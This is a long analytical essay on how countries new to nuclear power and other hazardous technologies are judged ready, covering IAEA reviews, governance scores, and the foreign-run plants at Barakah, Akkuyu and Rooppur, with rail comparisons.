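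Engineers had found cracks in the dams in 1998, according to Libya's chief prosecutor. The government hired a Turkish company to repair them in 2007, but work started only in 2010 and stopped the next year, when the uprising against Muammar Gaddafi began. State auditors reported in 2021 that the water ministry had not maintained the dams, although it had received more than US$2 million to do so. In 2022 the hydrologist Abdelwanis Ashoor warned that a large flood would be catastrophic for the city unless the government acted. In 2024 a court sentenced 12 officials to prison over the disaster.

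The storm was extreme, dropping more than 400 millimetres of rain in a day on the nearby town of Bayda. A flood that large might have overtopped the dams even if they had been in perfect condition, and a dam of rock and clay can wash away quickly once water runs over the top. Neglect may not have been the only cause. But besides repairing cracks, a working dam authority would have recalculated the largest likely flood as new rainfall data came in, enlarged the outlets if necessary, and moved people out of the valley before the storm. Officials in Derna gave conflicting orders that night and told some residents to stay at home.

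The builders could not have foreseen Libya's civil war. A dam needs so little daily attention that a government can neglect it for decades without seeing any effect, whereas an unmaintained power station would soon stop producing electricity.

### Designing for the operator who will run it

Designers should therefore specify a system for the people who will run it, including the least experienced crew on a night when something goes wrong. The seller can list every action the design requires of people and how quickly they must take it, then test a sample of the buyer's crews in a simulator without telling them which fault to expect. If many fail, the designers should automate the action, allow more time for it or remove the need for it. Boeing could have run such a test with Lion Air's pilots in 2017.

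Nuclear designers already have a version of this rule. *Safety of nuclear power; who learns from whom?*, by Wahlström, Haapanen and colleagues, describes a *30-minute rule*, under which a plant must give its operators 30 minutes before they have to take any critical action in an accident. That is 450 times the four seconds Boeing assumed. An aircraft can't always give its pilots half an hour, so its designers have more reason to make sure that one broken sensor can't cause an emergency.

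The same approach can apply to maintenance. At Loviisa, if an important safety component is out of order for more than three days, the operator must shut the plant down. A similar rule at Bhopal would have required the managers to empty the tanks once the refrigeration was off. But the managers there had ignored other rules, so a buyer with a weak regulator would do better to choose a process that needs no tanks.

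Wahlström and colleagues noted in the 1990s that, even after Bhopal, little had been done to set standards for transferring hazardous plants to developing countries. Union Carbide had adapted its design to local conditions by leaving out alarms that it thought India could not support. If a buyer can't maintain the electronics that make a process safe, the seller should offer a less dangerous process or decline the sale.

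## Judging whether a country is ready for nuclear power

Before a seller can decline to sell a reactor, somebody has to judge whether the buyer could run it safely. There are two established ways to do this. The IAEA publishes a checklist of what a new nuclear country needs and, if invited, sends experts to assess the country's progress. Academics have compared countries' scores for corruption, political stability and other aspects of governance, on the theory that a poorly governed state will probably run a reactor badly.

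### The IAEA's checklist

The checklist is IAEA's *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power* (2024), which the agency first published in 2007. It divides the preparation into three phases:

| Phase | Main work | Milestone at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Study energy needs, costs, possible sites and legal obligations | Ready to make an informed commitment |
| 2 | Pass nuclear laws, set up the regulator and the future operator, plan grid improvements | Ready to invite bids or negotiate a contract |
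| 3 | Sign the contract, license and build the plant, train the staff | Ready to operate the first plant |

In each phase the country works through the same 19 issues, including nuclear law, finance, staffing, emergency planning and radioactive waste. For the electricity grid, a country in Phase 1 roughly assesses whether the grid could survive the sudden loss of a large plant. In Phase 2 it studies the grid in detail and finds the money for improvements. Issues in Science and Technology's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Governance* says that a grid should have at least ten times the capacity of the reactor, so a 5,000-megawatt grid is too small for a standard 1,000-megawatt unit.

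The IAEA expects this preparation to take at least 10 to 15 years and the whole commitment, including dismantling the plant, to last about a century. A small reactor may shorten the preparation, but the 19 issues still apply.

The guide assumes that the country has a stable political, economic and social environment, which is a large assumption. The IAEA reviewed the plans of Niger and Sudan in 2018. Five years later, Sudan was in a civil war and Niger's army had overthrown the president. Neither country had come close to building a reactor, but a reactor ordered in 2018 would probably have been under construction by then.

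### Reviews by invitation

The IAEA offers three kinds of review that matter to a newcomer. An *Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review* (INIR) covers all 19 issues. The government requests it by letter and evaluates itself first. Then 8 to 11 experts, none from the host country, read the self-evaluation and interview officials for seven working days in Phase 1 or eleven in Phase 2. The IAEA's guidelines say the review is not an audit and should not be treated as a "release stamp". For example, a team can confirm that a country has surveyed possible sites, but it does not judge the survey's quality.

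An Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission compares a country's nuclear laws and regulator with the IAEA's safety standards. It examines how the regulator licenses, inspects and punishes operators, and has a special module for newcomers, according to *The Role of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Integrated Regulatory Review Service* (IAEA, 2016). The host again assesses itself first, and it agrees with the agency which facilities and activities the team will review, according to *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS)* (IAEA). An Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) visits a single plant and examines how its staff operate and maintain it. States request both kinds of mission, according to *Establishing the Safety Infrastructure for a Nuclear Power Programme* (IAEA). However, EU law requires member states to complete a regulatory peer review every ten years, according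 to *The Key Role of the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service* (NucNet).

A country that ignores the findings faces no penalty from the IAEA. It can keep an INIR report off the agency's website by objecting in writing within three months. If it invites a follow-up mission, the team may record "No action taken" against a recommendation, but nothing further happens. The agency also cannot forbid a country to build a reactor. IAEA's *Infrastructure development* calls launching a nuclear programme a sovereign decision that the agency does not influence.

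A country that requests an INIR mission is supposed to commit to a follow-up visit 18 to 30 months later, but many skip it. The IAEA's account of the first ten years lists 30 missions to 21 countries by April 2020. Eighteen were first visits for Phase 1 or 2 that took place by the end of 2017, early enough for a follow-up, but only five of these had been followed by one. Some of the other countries had moved on to the next phase or lost interest in nuclear power, so a missing visit isn't always a sign of neglect.

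The reviews also tend to come late. A Phase 2 mission is meant to establish whether a country is ready to negotiate a contract, but the United Arab Emirates ordered its reactors in December 2009 and had its mission in 2011. Turkey signed its agreement with Russia in 2010 and had its mission in 2013. Egypt completed its main contracts in 2017 and had its mission in 2019. A team that arrives two years after the signing can still improve the regulator, but its findings are unlikely to stop the purchase.

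The teams found many of the same gaps from country to country. Most countries in Phase 2 did not yet have a comprehensive nuclear law, and many still had to make sure their regulator was independent and had enough staff. Some new regulators had taken independence so far that they hardly talked to the future operator. In several countries, the plant project was advancing faster than the laws and institutions needed to support it. The IAEA warns that this may cause delays and extra costs. A regulator that is still hiring when construction starts may also fail to catch bad work before concrete covers it.

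Japan's experience shows how little can change after a review finds a problem. An IRRS mission spent six days there in June 2007, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007). The team praised the country for updating its nuclear laws and government arrangements, according to an annex to the IAEA's report on Fukushima. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan later pointed out that the review was limited in scope and that the government had not asked for the follow-up. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator, said in 2016 that the team had also raised a problem with inspections and that Japan had never acted on it, according to *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016). A new team found that year that inspections were still too weak. By 2020 Japan's new regulator could inspect a plant at any time without warning, Nuclear Engineering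 International reports. Better inspections in 2007 might not have prevented the accident at Fukushima Daiichi, whose main weakness was that it stood too low above the sea, but the reform took thirteen years and came only after that disaster.

### Scores for governance

A checklist shows what a government has set up for its nuclear programme, while governance indicators measure how well the country is governed more broadly. *Nuclear power without nuclear proliferation?* (Miller and Sagan, 2009) compared the 30 or so countries that then had nuclear power with about 50 that had asked the IAEA for help in exploring it. It used four of the World Bank's governance indicators and a separate democracy score. The aspiring countries had a significantly lower average on every measure.

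The result is less alarming than it sounds, because asking the IAEA for advice commits a country to very little. Miller and Sagan call their figures a worst case and expected many of these countries to get no further. The few that order a reactor may differ greatly from the average of the 50. Miller and Sagan also compare aspiring countries with nuclear states that have had decades to become richer and better governed since they started.

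In their data, India and Pakistan had the most terrorist incidents over the previous five years, with 4,462 and 3,687, and both already had reactors. But if all the aspiring countries built reactors, they would make up six of the ten countries with nuclear power that had the most incidents.

The *Survey of Emerging Nuclear Energy States*, a Canadian project from about the same time, combined the two methods. It used the IAEA's milestones to track 30 developing countries with an official interest in nuclear power, and found that the vast majority could not claim to have reached even the first. *Issues in Science and Technology* also reported that only three of the 30, Oman, Qatar and the Emirates, scored above 5 out of 10 on Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, and that 13 had neither signed nor ratified the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the main treaty on the subject.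 Bangladesh, Kuwait and Nigeria had joined the treaty but did not attend its required peer review meetings.

Attendance at the meetings is a better test than a general score because it is a nuclear obligation and costs little more than air fares. A government that skips the meetings may well neglect harder obligations too.

*Issues in Science and Technology* predicted that high costs would keep most of the 30 countries out of nuclear power, and they did. Only Iran, Belarus, the Emirates and Bangladesh have since connected a power reactor to the grid. But these were not the best-governed countries, since three of the four had a corruption score of 5 or below. *Failing the formative phase* (Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell, 2021) found that the spread of nuclear power depended largely on how close a country was to a major supplier, the size of its economy, growth in its electricity demand, and its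 dependence on imported energy. A country with a willing supplier and a growing need for electricity may therefore get a reactor even if its government is weak.

Several other assessments of "readiness" also measure whether a country can build a plant, not whether it can run one safely. *Ready for nuclear energy?* (Jewell, 2011) compared conditions in 52 interested countries with those in which earlier programmes had developed. CEU's *New Scientist quotes research from Jessica Jewell* (2011) says that nuclear power had succeeded in large or wealthy, politically stable economies, while many of the new candidates were small, poor and unstable. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body with an interest in where new plants will be ordered, grades countries on policy, institutions, projects and the chance that they will meet their own targets in its *Assessment of readiness and progress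 towards national targets for nuclear capacity*.

### Comparing 126 countries

Michael Ford and Ahmed Abdulla made the most ambitious comparison, covering 126 countries from 2001 to 2015. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *How Many Countries Are Ready for Nuclear-Powered Electricity?*, they combined economic and institutional risks using *data envelopment analysis*, a method that Ford (2017) had already used in a doctoral thesis. It avoids the need to decide how much corruption, say, should count against national income. Each country gets whatever weights make it look best, provided that no country scores above 100 per cent with the same weights:

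$$\text{score}_k = \max_{u,v \ge 0} \frac{\sum_r u_r\, y_{rk}}{\sum_i v_i\, x_{ik}} \quad \text{where} \quad \frac{\sum_r u_r\, y_{rj}}{\sum_i v_i\, x_{ij}} \le 1 \ \text{ for every country } j$$

Here the *y*s are a country's results, the *x*s are the resources it uses, and *u* and *v* are the weights. Suppose, to keep it simple, that two countries use the same resources, so that only the results matter:

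| | Economy | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 8 | 4 |
| Country B | 4 | 3 |

Country A scores 100 per cent whether only the economy counts or only institutions do. Country B scores 50 per cent on the economy alone and 75 per cent on institutions alone. Any mixture of the two puts B between those figures, so the method gives it 75 per cent, the highest score it can get.

The example also shows two weaknesses. First, if B's institutions improved from 3 to 4, it would score 100 per cent, level with A, even though its economy would still be half as strong. Second, at least one country always scores 100 per cent, however bad the whole group is. A high score means that a country compares well with the others in the data, which may not be good enough for a reactor. Researchers can reduce the first problem by limiting the weights, but the second is part of the method.

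Ford and Abdulla also matched reactors to grid size. They considered ordinary large reactors for countries with more than 10,000 megawatts of generating capacity, reactors of up to 20 megawatts for countries with less than 500 megawatts, and small modular reactors for those in between. Once they accounted for risk, about 80 per cent of nuclear power would go to richer countries with better institutions, although more than 85 per cent of the future need for low-carbon electricity is in poorer countries with weaker institutions.

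A strict rule on governance would therefore exclude most of the countries where new reactors could replace the most coal and gas. Ford and Abdulla conclude that these countries need help to improve their institutions. They place Malaysia, Vietnam, Brunei, Oman and Qatar above the median on both economy and institutions, and describe Thailand and Saudi Arabia as having strong economies but weaker institutions. Bangladesh is not among these seven countries, although it got its reactor before any of them.

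### The 2026 index

*Institutional Legitimacy and Sustainable Nuclear Energy Governance* (2026) tries to link governance directly to countries' compliance with nuclear rules. It compares five advanced programmes (the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Finland) with five it calls emerging (Turkey, the Emirates, Egypt, Brazil and Pakistan). It scores each country on trust, equity, transparency and inclusion, using official documents and reviews, and averages the four scores into a governance index. A separate compliance score draws on inspections, enforcement and peer reviews. According to the article, the index accounts for 72 per cent of the variation in compliance, and each extra 0.1 on the index is associated with a compliance score 0.085 higher.

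The published scores give different results, so at least one set of figures must be wrong. If we average the four scores for each country and repeat the calculation, the index accounts for 93 per cent of the variation in compliance, and an extra 0.1 on the index goes with only 0.06 more compliance. The Emirates' average comes to 0.575, although the article says that no emerging country scored above 0.53.

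Even the stronger correlation would prove little, because it comes mainly from the gap between the two groups, and almost any measure on which established nuclear countries do well would produce something similar. Among Turkey, the Emirates, Brazil and Pakistan, the countries with a higher index have slightly lower compliance on average. The trust score already includes evidence that a country complies with safeguards against weapons, so it overlaps with what it is supposed to explain. For France, Finland and Brazil, every score cites the same 2016 slide presentation about the IAEA's regulatory reviews. Pakistan has had a power reactor since 1971, so it hardly counts as an emerging nuclear country, and Egypt has a compliance score but no power reactor to inspect. The article describes its findings as exploratory, and a buyer or seller should not rely on them.

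### From scores to accidents

None of these studies tests whether low scores lead to reactor accidents. The World Bank's indicators and the Corruption Perceptions Index rest largely on opinions, which are probably influenced a good deal by a country's wealth and reputation. The scores also describe the state as a whole, whereas a reactor depends on one operator and one regulator. Nigeria's reformed aviation regulator did much better than a national average would suggest. Japan scored well on the World Bank's indicators in 2010, the year before the Fukushima accident, but its nuclear regulator did much worse than that score would suggest.

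The three best-known reactor accidents are very weak evidence about whether newcomers are more dangerous. Critics of the scores can also point out that all three happened in countries that had run power reactors for more than twenty years: the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan. But most of the world's reactors are in experienced countries, so most accidents should happen there anyway. If newcomers accounted for 5 per cent of all reactor operation and were five times as dangerous as everyone else, there would still be about an even chance that all three accidents happened somewhere else.

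### South Korea, India and Pakistan

We can also test the scores by considering how earlier newcomers would have scored. The World Bank's series begins in 1996, so we have to estimate, but three cases are fairly easy to guess.

South Korea began building its first reactor in 1972, when income per head was only about $300 a year. President Park Chung-hee declared martial law and dissolved the parliament that same year. Valentine and Sovacool studied how nuclear power started in South Korea and Japan, and found a strong state, central planning, faith in technical experts, little civic activism, and a political authority that did not tolerate challenges. South Korea might therefore have scored quite well for government effectiveness and very badly for democracy. The conditions that let a government build quickly can also discourage people from reporting faults.

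India's first nuclear power station, at Tarapur, started up in 1969, when the average income was little more than $100 a year. India was a democracy with capable scientists, but it would have failed a readiness test that gave much weight to wealth.

Pakistan would have failed almost any test of readiness for nuclear power when it started its first reactor. The reactor, near Karachi, joined the grid in October 1971 under a military government. That December the country lost a war and its eastern half became Bangladesh. Canada, which had supplied the reactor, ended its nuclear cooperation five years later. Pakistan then had to make its own fuel and many of its own spare parts, but it kept the reactor running until 2021.

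None of the three countries has had a meltdown in roughly 1,500 reactor-years between them, but that record is too short to show that the scores would have raised false alarms. The world has had about one major release of radiation per 7,500 reactor-years. Even if these countries had been three times as dangerous as the average, they would have had a 55 per cent chance of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without one. Their records also include the fire at Narora and South Korea's forged certificates, the kinds of failure that a low governance score should predict.

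A warning about nuclear weapons, Miller and Sagan's main concern, would have been right. India and Pakistan built bombs, and South Korea is on Miller and Sagan's list of countries that began, or probably began, a secret weapons programme while belonging to the treaty that forbids it. Every country on the list was undemocratic at the time. Governance scores may therefore be more useful for judging what a government will do with nuclear technology than how carefully its engineers will run a reactor.

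### Why some would use the scores anyway

Defenders of the scores reply that nobody can wait for better evidence. If newcomers had 20 reactors in total and were three times as dangerous as the world average, they would have one major release every 125 years on average. Researchers would need several such releases to measure the difference with any confidence. An article in *Issues in Science and Technology* argues that the first nuclear countries learned partly by trial and error, but this is no longer possible or permissible. In *Beyond the Gigawatts*, Dalton, Frazar and colleagues (2025) expect some developing countries to have new regulators and operators with little experience or capacity. They want governments and companies to deal with long-term problems early, because these are easy to put off while everyone is focused on building plants.

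This is a good argument for using the scores as a warning. In aviation, where accidents are common enough to study, better oversight is associated with fewer deaths, and the same is probably true to some extent of reactors. But the argument does not support treating a score as an estimate of risk or refusing nuclear power to every country below some threshold. If a refused country burns coal instead, that also harms people.

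Sellers and lenders can use a low score to decide where to look more closely. For example, they can ask whether the regulator has ever held up the project over a safety problem, and how the government responded. A regulator that approved every stage on time while INIR teams were reporting that it lacked staff is a worse sign than a low national score for corruption. A country could also agree in the purchase contract to publish its INIR and IRRS reports and invite the follow-up missions, so that bad findings would at least become public.

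### The next first reactors

About 30 newcomer countries were considering nuclear power or planning a first plant in 2024, according to a news release on Public (2024). After Bangladesh, Turkey and Egypt are the furthest along. Turkey began construction at Akkuyu in 2018, and Egypt began at El Dabaa in 2022. Egypt plans four large Russian reactors on its Mediterranean coast (World Nuclear News, *Egypt completes IAEA nuclear power infrastructure mission*). Poland and Uzbekistan are further back. Poland has chosen American reactors and a site on the Baltic, and Uzbekistan has ordered Russian reactors. Kazakhstan has also picked Russia to build a plant, but it is not entirely a newcomer because it ran a Soviet reactor until 1999.

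The aspiring countries that are furthest along do not look especially strong on the measures in these studies. An article in *Issues in Science and Technology* listed Bangladesh among the countries with especially poor World Bank scores for regulation. Turkey was one of the six aspiring countries in Miller and Sagan's top ten for terrorism, and Egypt has the lowest score in the 2026 index, though that may not mean much. All three have had INIR missions, but only Bangladesh had invited a follow-up by April 2020. They all chose Russia as their supplier, and much will depend on how far its experience can make up for what they lack.

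## Bringing in foreign operators and regulators

Turkey, Bangladesh and the United Arab Emirates each brought in foreign nuclear experience that would have taken them decades to build up. Turkey and Bangladesh bought the same type of Russian reactor. A Russian company will own and run Turkey's plant at Akkuyu, but a local state company runs Bangladesh's plant at Rooppur, with Russian specialists working beside its staff for the first few years. The United Arab Emirates created its own operator and regulator for its Korean reactors at Barakah and gave many of the senior jobs to foreigners.

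| Plant | Licence-holder | Who can order a shutdown | Who pays after an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barakah | Nawah, 82% owned by the Emirati state and 18% by a Korean company | The Emirati regulator, FANR | Nawah, up to about US$600 million |
| Akkuyu | Akkuyu Nuclear, owned by Russia's state nuclear corporation, Rosatom | The Turkish regulator, NDK | Akkuyu Nuclear, up to €700 million |
| Rooppur | Bangladeshi state bodies | The Bangladeshi regulator, BAERA | In practice, the Bangladeshi state |

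International treaties on nuclear liability make the operator pay even if the supplier caused the accident. The limits in the table would cover only a small part of the compensation for an accident like Fukushima, for which TEPCO has paid more than 10 trillion yen, dozens of times Turkey's limit. Akkuyu Nuclear will also have few assets apart from the plant, which would be worthless after a meltdown. Unless the Russian government chose to pay more, the rest of the cost would fall on the Turkish government or the victims.

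Foreign ownership also left it unclear who should pay for the Bhopal disaster. Union Carbide owned just over half of the Indian company but argued that it had not run the plant. India claimed about US$3 billion, and Union Carbide settled for US$470 million in 1989.

### Hired experts at Barakah

The Emirates recruited experts from several countries. William Travers, once the most senior staff official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, was the first head of FANR. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, chaired a board of foreign advisers. Mark Reddemann, an American, ran Nawah as it prepared to load its first fuel. Nawah also signed support contracts with Korea's reactor operator and France's EDF.

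The Emirates had planned to start the first reactor in 2017, and the builders had essentially finished it by early 2018. Nawah then reviewed its own readiness, decided that its staff needed more time, and put off loading the fuel. FANR granted the operating licence in February 2020. The builders also had to repair hollow spaces in the concrete of at least two containment buildings, so training was not the only problem. The delay gave the crews two more years of practice before they had to run a live reactor.

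Waiting two years cost about US$1.3 billion in lost electricity, assuming a price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 1,400-megawatt reactor running at 85 per cent of its capacity would have produced about 21 terawatt-hours in that time. The Emirates could afford the loss and had gas-fired power stations to use in the meantime.

All four reactors have been in commercial operation since September 2024. Their owner, the state nuclear company ENEC, says they produce about 40 terawatt-hours a year, which is a quarter of the country's electricity and about 82 per cent of their maximum possible output. According to TRENDS MENA, an IAEA team that returned five years after a 2017 review found that the operator had strengthened safety by acting on the earlier findings. These results are encouraging, but the plant's record is still short.

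The Emirates now also helps review other countries' nuclear plants. World Nuclear News' *IAEA mission sees commitment to safety at Shin Kori 2* (2026) lists an expert from the Emirates on the team that spent 16 days inspecting a plant in South Korea, which sold the Emirates its reactors.

Will Dalrymple, then editor of Nuclear Engineering International, complained around the time of the Fukushima accident that contracts forbade Barakah's suppliers to discuss their work and that ENEC had refused his requests for information. He thought a newcomer had the most to lose from cutting itself off. Blix's board did publish its reports, and ENEC itself announced the first reactor's delay. But foreign employees have another reason to keep quiet, because their right to live in the country usually depends on their job, and visiting reviewers cannot easily tell whether they are holding something back.

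When the first reactor started, Emiratis made up about 60 per cent of ENEC's workforce. This figure includes office staff, so it does not show whether the plant could run without foreigners. The first operators FANR licensed, in 2019, included Emiratis and foreigners. The share of Emiratis among licensed shift supervisors would better show how much expertise would remain if the foreigners left.

Wealth may explain much of Barakah's success, because the Emirates could afford the advisers, the foreign operators and the two-year wait. Dalrymple also partly credited the oil industry, which had brought international safety standards and professional contractors to the country. South Korea was poor when it imported its first American reactors in the 1970s and still learned to run, build and export them, so a newcomer can succeed without being rich. But South Korea took more than thirty years, and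 the Emirates was trying to do much of the same in ten.

### A Russian owner at Akkuyu

Under a *build-own-operate* contract, a foreign supplier finances, builds, owns and runs the plant. The local electricity company only provides the land or buys the power, according to the Society for Risk Analysis's summary of a study by Ford and Abdulla. The study suggests this arrangement for countries with weak institutions. Akkuyu is the first nuclear plant to use it.

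Russian companies must keep at least 51 per cent of the project under the 2010 agreement. Turkey promised to buy 70 per cent of the output of the first two reactors, and 30 per cent of the output of the other two, for 15 years at 12.35 US cents per kilowatt-hour. If one of the first two reactors stops, its owner loses about US$2.5 million a day in guaranteed sales. A Russian company bears this loss, not the Turkish treasury, which may make it easier for the Turkish regulator to order a shutdown. But Turkey also buys much of its gas from Russia, so its ministers might worry about the diplomatic consequences.

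The first reactor was still being tested in late November 2026. According to World Nuclear News' *Hot and cold testing under way for Turkey's Akkuyu 1* (2026), engineers were heating the cooling water to its working temperature of 285°C with dummy fuel in the core. NDK will then inspect the reactor and decide whether real fuel can be loaded. Rosatom's head, Alexei Likhachev, hoped to start loading it in December and said the company had promised to begin the start-up in 2026. The 2010 agreement aimed for a working reactor within seven years of the permits, and Turkey issued the construction licence in 2018, so the project is already late. NDK will have to make its decision while both its own government and the operator are eager to meet the deadline.

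Turkey created its nuclear regulator, NDK, in July 2018, three months after an older agency had licensed construction of the Akkuyu plant. In 2013, an IAEA team had advised Turkey to strengthen its regulator and make a national plan for training staff. Turkey has since sent more than 300 students to Russian universities. It also hired a Czech institute, ÚJV Řež, to help review Akkuyu's licence application. The Czech Republic has run Russian-designed reactors for decades, so its engineers knew the technology well enough to question Rosatom's claims, and they didn't work for Rosatom.

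Dalton and colleagues warn that build-own-operate contracts can divide responsibilities in ways that leave gaps over a plant's life. Paying for dismantling may be one such gap at Akkuyu. For each kilowatt-hour that Turkey buys under the agreement, the owner pays 0.15 cents into a fund for closing the plant. If all four reactors run at 90 per cent of capacity, this will raise about US$430 million over the agreement's 15 years, probably far less than dismantling them will cost. The rest will depend on later payments from a company that may by then expect little further income.

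A plant with a foreign owner also has no local customer to check the builder's work. Egypt will own the Russian reactors at El Dabaa, and *‘Deliberate negligence’* (Makuch, 2026) reports that its nuclear plants authority wrote to Rosatom in June about "defects" in several of them and violations of safety culture. An anonymous intelligence official supplied the letter, and a customer's complaint does not prove that the builder is at fault, but somebody on the Egyptian side was looking for faults. At Akkuyu the builder and the owner belong to the same corporation, so checking the work falls almost entirely to NDK.

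### A supported start at Rooppur

At Rooppur, Bangladesh and its Russian supplier can check each other. Rosatom wrote to Bangladesh that it was concerned inexperienced people were getting key positions, according to Prothom Alo's *Transmission line commissioned, yet Rooppur not ready*. Indian experts also visit at Bangladesh's request to help supervise the Russian contractor.

Bangladesh's atomic energy commission owns the Rooppur plant, and a state company, NPCBL, operates it. The nuclear regulator, BAERA, approves the start-up in stages. In late October 2026 it allowed the first reactor's power to rise after receiving reports on earlier physics tests, according to bdnews24.com's *Rooppur's first unit cleared to begin power startup* (2026). World Nuclear News reported that the reactor supplied 350 of its 1,200 megawatts in its first test on the grid that November.

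BAERA has made the project wait at least once. The government had announced, on Rosatom's advice, that fuel loading would begin on 7 April 2026. Nuclear Engineering International reports that BAERA was still reviewing documents on that date, and it issued the licence nine days later. The delay is a good sign, but it doesn't show whether BAERA would stop a working reactor over a safety fault. BAERA and the plant's owner both answer to the science ministry, an arrangement with some of the weaknesses that Japan's had before 2011.

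Reviewers found gaps at both the operator and the regulator. The IAEA (2025) sent 14 experts to Rooppur before fuel loading. They described the staff as knowledgeable and professional, but asked for improvements in fire protection, supervision of operations and care of equipment during testing. Nuclear Engineering International reported that an earlier IAEA mission had told the regulator, BAERA, to plan for enough qualified staff. An opinion article in The Daily Star, *What must change before Rooppur nuclear plant goes live*, said Bangladesh had not yet written most of the regulations it needed to operate the plant.

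Another IAEA team spent ten days reviewing Bangladesh's emergency plans in November 2026. According to bdnews24.com's *IAEA outlines five steps to strengthen Bangladesh’s nuclear emergency preparedness* (2026), the team praised a new clinic and the training of firefighters. But it told the government to clarify which agency does what, finish its national protection strategy and hold full-scale drills. The reactor had started its first chain reaction on 11 October, before Bangladesh had finished planning how to protect the people nearby. Rosatom can't do much about this, because an evacuation depends on local police, hospitals and officials.

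It is also unclear who is in charge of the control room. NPCBL is the operator, but Voice7 News reports that Russian experts will run the plant at first and that Bangladeshis should take over fully after three years. If a Russian specialist and a Bangladeshi supervisor disagree in an emergency, both need to know in advance whose decision counts. The pilots who fought over the controls at Jeju in 1994 were a Canadian captain and a Korean first officer. A plant with a mixed crew should put in writing who has the final say and practise such disagreements in the simulator.

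The knowledge may also be lost when staff leave. The New Nation reports that 51 NPCBL employees have passed BAERA's examinations and hold licences, and that more than 1,500 other staff are gaining practical experience. NDTV's *Bangladesh enters nuclear era as 2,400 MW power plant begins fuel loading* describes a three-way agreement with Russia under which India also trained some of the plant's staff.

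If each reactor needs 30 licensed people, in six crews of five, 51 are enough for the first reactor but not for two. If a tenth of them leave each year and nobody replaces them, only 30 will remain after five years. Engineers with Russian training and a licence could earn far more abroad. NPCBL also dismissed 18 employees in May 2025, after protests over working conditions and calls for the managing director to go. Whatever the merits of the dispute, dismissals after a protest can discourage others from reporting problems.

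Bangladesh would also find it harder than the Emirates to wait until its staff were ready. The project's cost has risen by about a fifth, to 1.39 trillion taka, and the country is short of electricity.

### High-speed railways in Taiwan and Indonesia

Taiwan's high-speed railway shows that a new operator can run imported technology well, even when it comes from several countries. A private company opened the 345 km line in January 2007 under a government concession. It had first planned to buy French and German trains, and it designed the tunnels and much of the track to European standards. In 1998 a high-speed train derailed at Eschede in Germany, killing 101 people, and in 1999 a severe earthquake struck Taiwan. The company switched to trains and signalling from Japan, which had long experience of running fast trains in an earthquake zone.

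The line therefore had Japanese trains and German track switches. Japanese engineers objected to the mixture, and signalling problems helped delay the opening by more than a year. Many of the first drivers were French or German, though Taiwanese drivers gradually replaced them. Controllers spoke to the foreign drivers in English.

No passenger died in a train accident in the line's first eighteen years. An earthquake in March 2010 derailed part of one train near Tainan, but nobody was hurt. The line averaged 140 trains a day over that period, or about 900,000 runs in total. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 fatal accidents per million runs, ten times the upper limit for the Tokaido line. The record is reassuring for India, which may also combine Japanese and European equipment, but it is too short to show that Taiwan has matched Japan's safety.

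Taiwan's older railway had a much worse record. In October 2018 one of its Japanese-built express trains took a curve too fast and derailed, killing 18 people. The driver had switched off the automatic protection, and the control centre received no warning because of a wiring mistake by the manufacturer. In April 2021 another express hit a truck that had slid onto the line from a building site, killing 49 people.

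The older railway has level crossings, sharper curves and slow trains on the same tracks, so it is harder to run safely. But both railways use Japanese trains and operate in the same country, so neither the equipment's origin nor national culture can explain the difference in their records.

Indonesia's 142 km high-speed line from Jakarta to Bandung opened in October 2023. Indonesian state companies own 60 per cent of the operator, and Chinese companies own the rest. Chinese drivers ran the first trains with Indonesian trainees beside them, and the operator has been handing the work over in stages.

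The line had no fatal passenger accident in its first two years, or about 36,000 runs at 50 trains a day. That record is compatible with an underlying rate as high as one fatal accident every 12,000 runs, so it is almost no help in judging the handover. The operator could learn more by testing whether Indonesian maintenance crews can find an unfamiliar fault without calling their Chinese colleagues.

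Financial trouble could be a bigger danger than the change of drivers. Indonesia chose China over Japan to build the line in 2015 partly because China did not ask for a government guarantee. Costs then rose, and the government put in public money anyway. The line has since lost a lot of money, and by late 2025 its Indonesian owners wanted to renegotiate the Chinese loans. An operator that can't pay its interest has a strong reason to put off maintenance, regardless of who trained its staff.

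### Relying on a supplier during a political dispute

A country that buys a reactor will need fuel, spare parts and advice from its supplier for decades. The Lowy Institute's *The half-life of Bangladesh's Russia deal* points out that after an uprising overthrew Sheikh Hasina, whose government had ordered the Rooppur nuclear plant, the plant still needed Russian support.

Disputes between Russia and Western governments have disrupted both projects. In late 2022 Bangladesh turned away a Russian ship carrying equipment for Rooppur because the ship was under US sanctions. Germany's Siemens Energy withheld electrical equipment for Akkuyu, so Rosatom had to buy replacements in China. The United States also froze about US$2 billion that Russia was sending to pay for the plant. In July 2026 Likhachev blamed "external challenges", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Rosatom says Akkuyu plant enters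 final pre-start phase*.

These disputes delayed construction, which is expensive but not dangerous. If Russia stopped supporting a working reactor, the risk would depend on who was running it. Pakistan kept its Canadian reactor running after Canada withdrew because its own engineers operated it and learned to make the fuel. If Russian staff left Akkuyu suddenly, Turkey would need enough licensed staff of its own to shut the reactors down and keep the fuel cool. A host country can use the contract to require these staff, copies of the design documents, and a legal right to take over the plant.

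Finding another fuel supplier takes longer. Ukraine and Finland now use American fuel in older Russian-designed reactors, but the fuel took years to develop and test. Turkey is discussing its next reactors with Canada, South Korea and China. Using several suppliers would make Turkey less dependent on Russia, but its regulator would have to understand several designs.

### Borrowing a regulator

A new regulator can rely partly on approvals by a more experienced one, as countries that import aircraft already do. Reactor regulators have no general agreement to accept each other's decisions, but a country new to nuclear power usually buys a design that the supplier's regulator has already approved for a *reference plant* in the supplier's country. The UAE's nuclear regulator, FANR, used the Korean regulator's review of the Shin-Kori plant and concentrated on what would differ in the Emirates,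 such as the hotter air and seawater.

Accepting another regulator's conclusions saves a great deal of work but removes an independent check. If each regulator misses a particular design flaw one time in ten, two separate reviews could cut that to one time in a hundred at best, while accepting the first regulator's conclusions leaves the rate at one in ten. An independent review is especially valuable in Bangladesh because Russia's government owns the supplier and controls the regulator that first approved the design.

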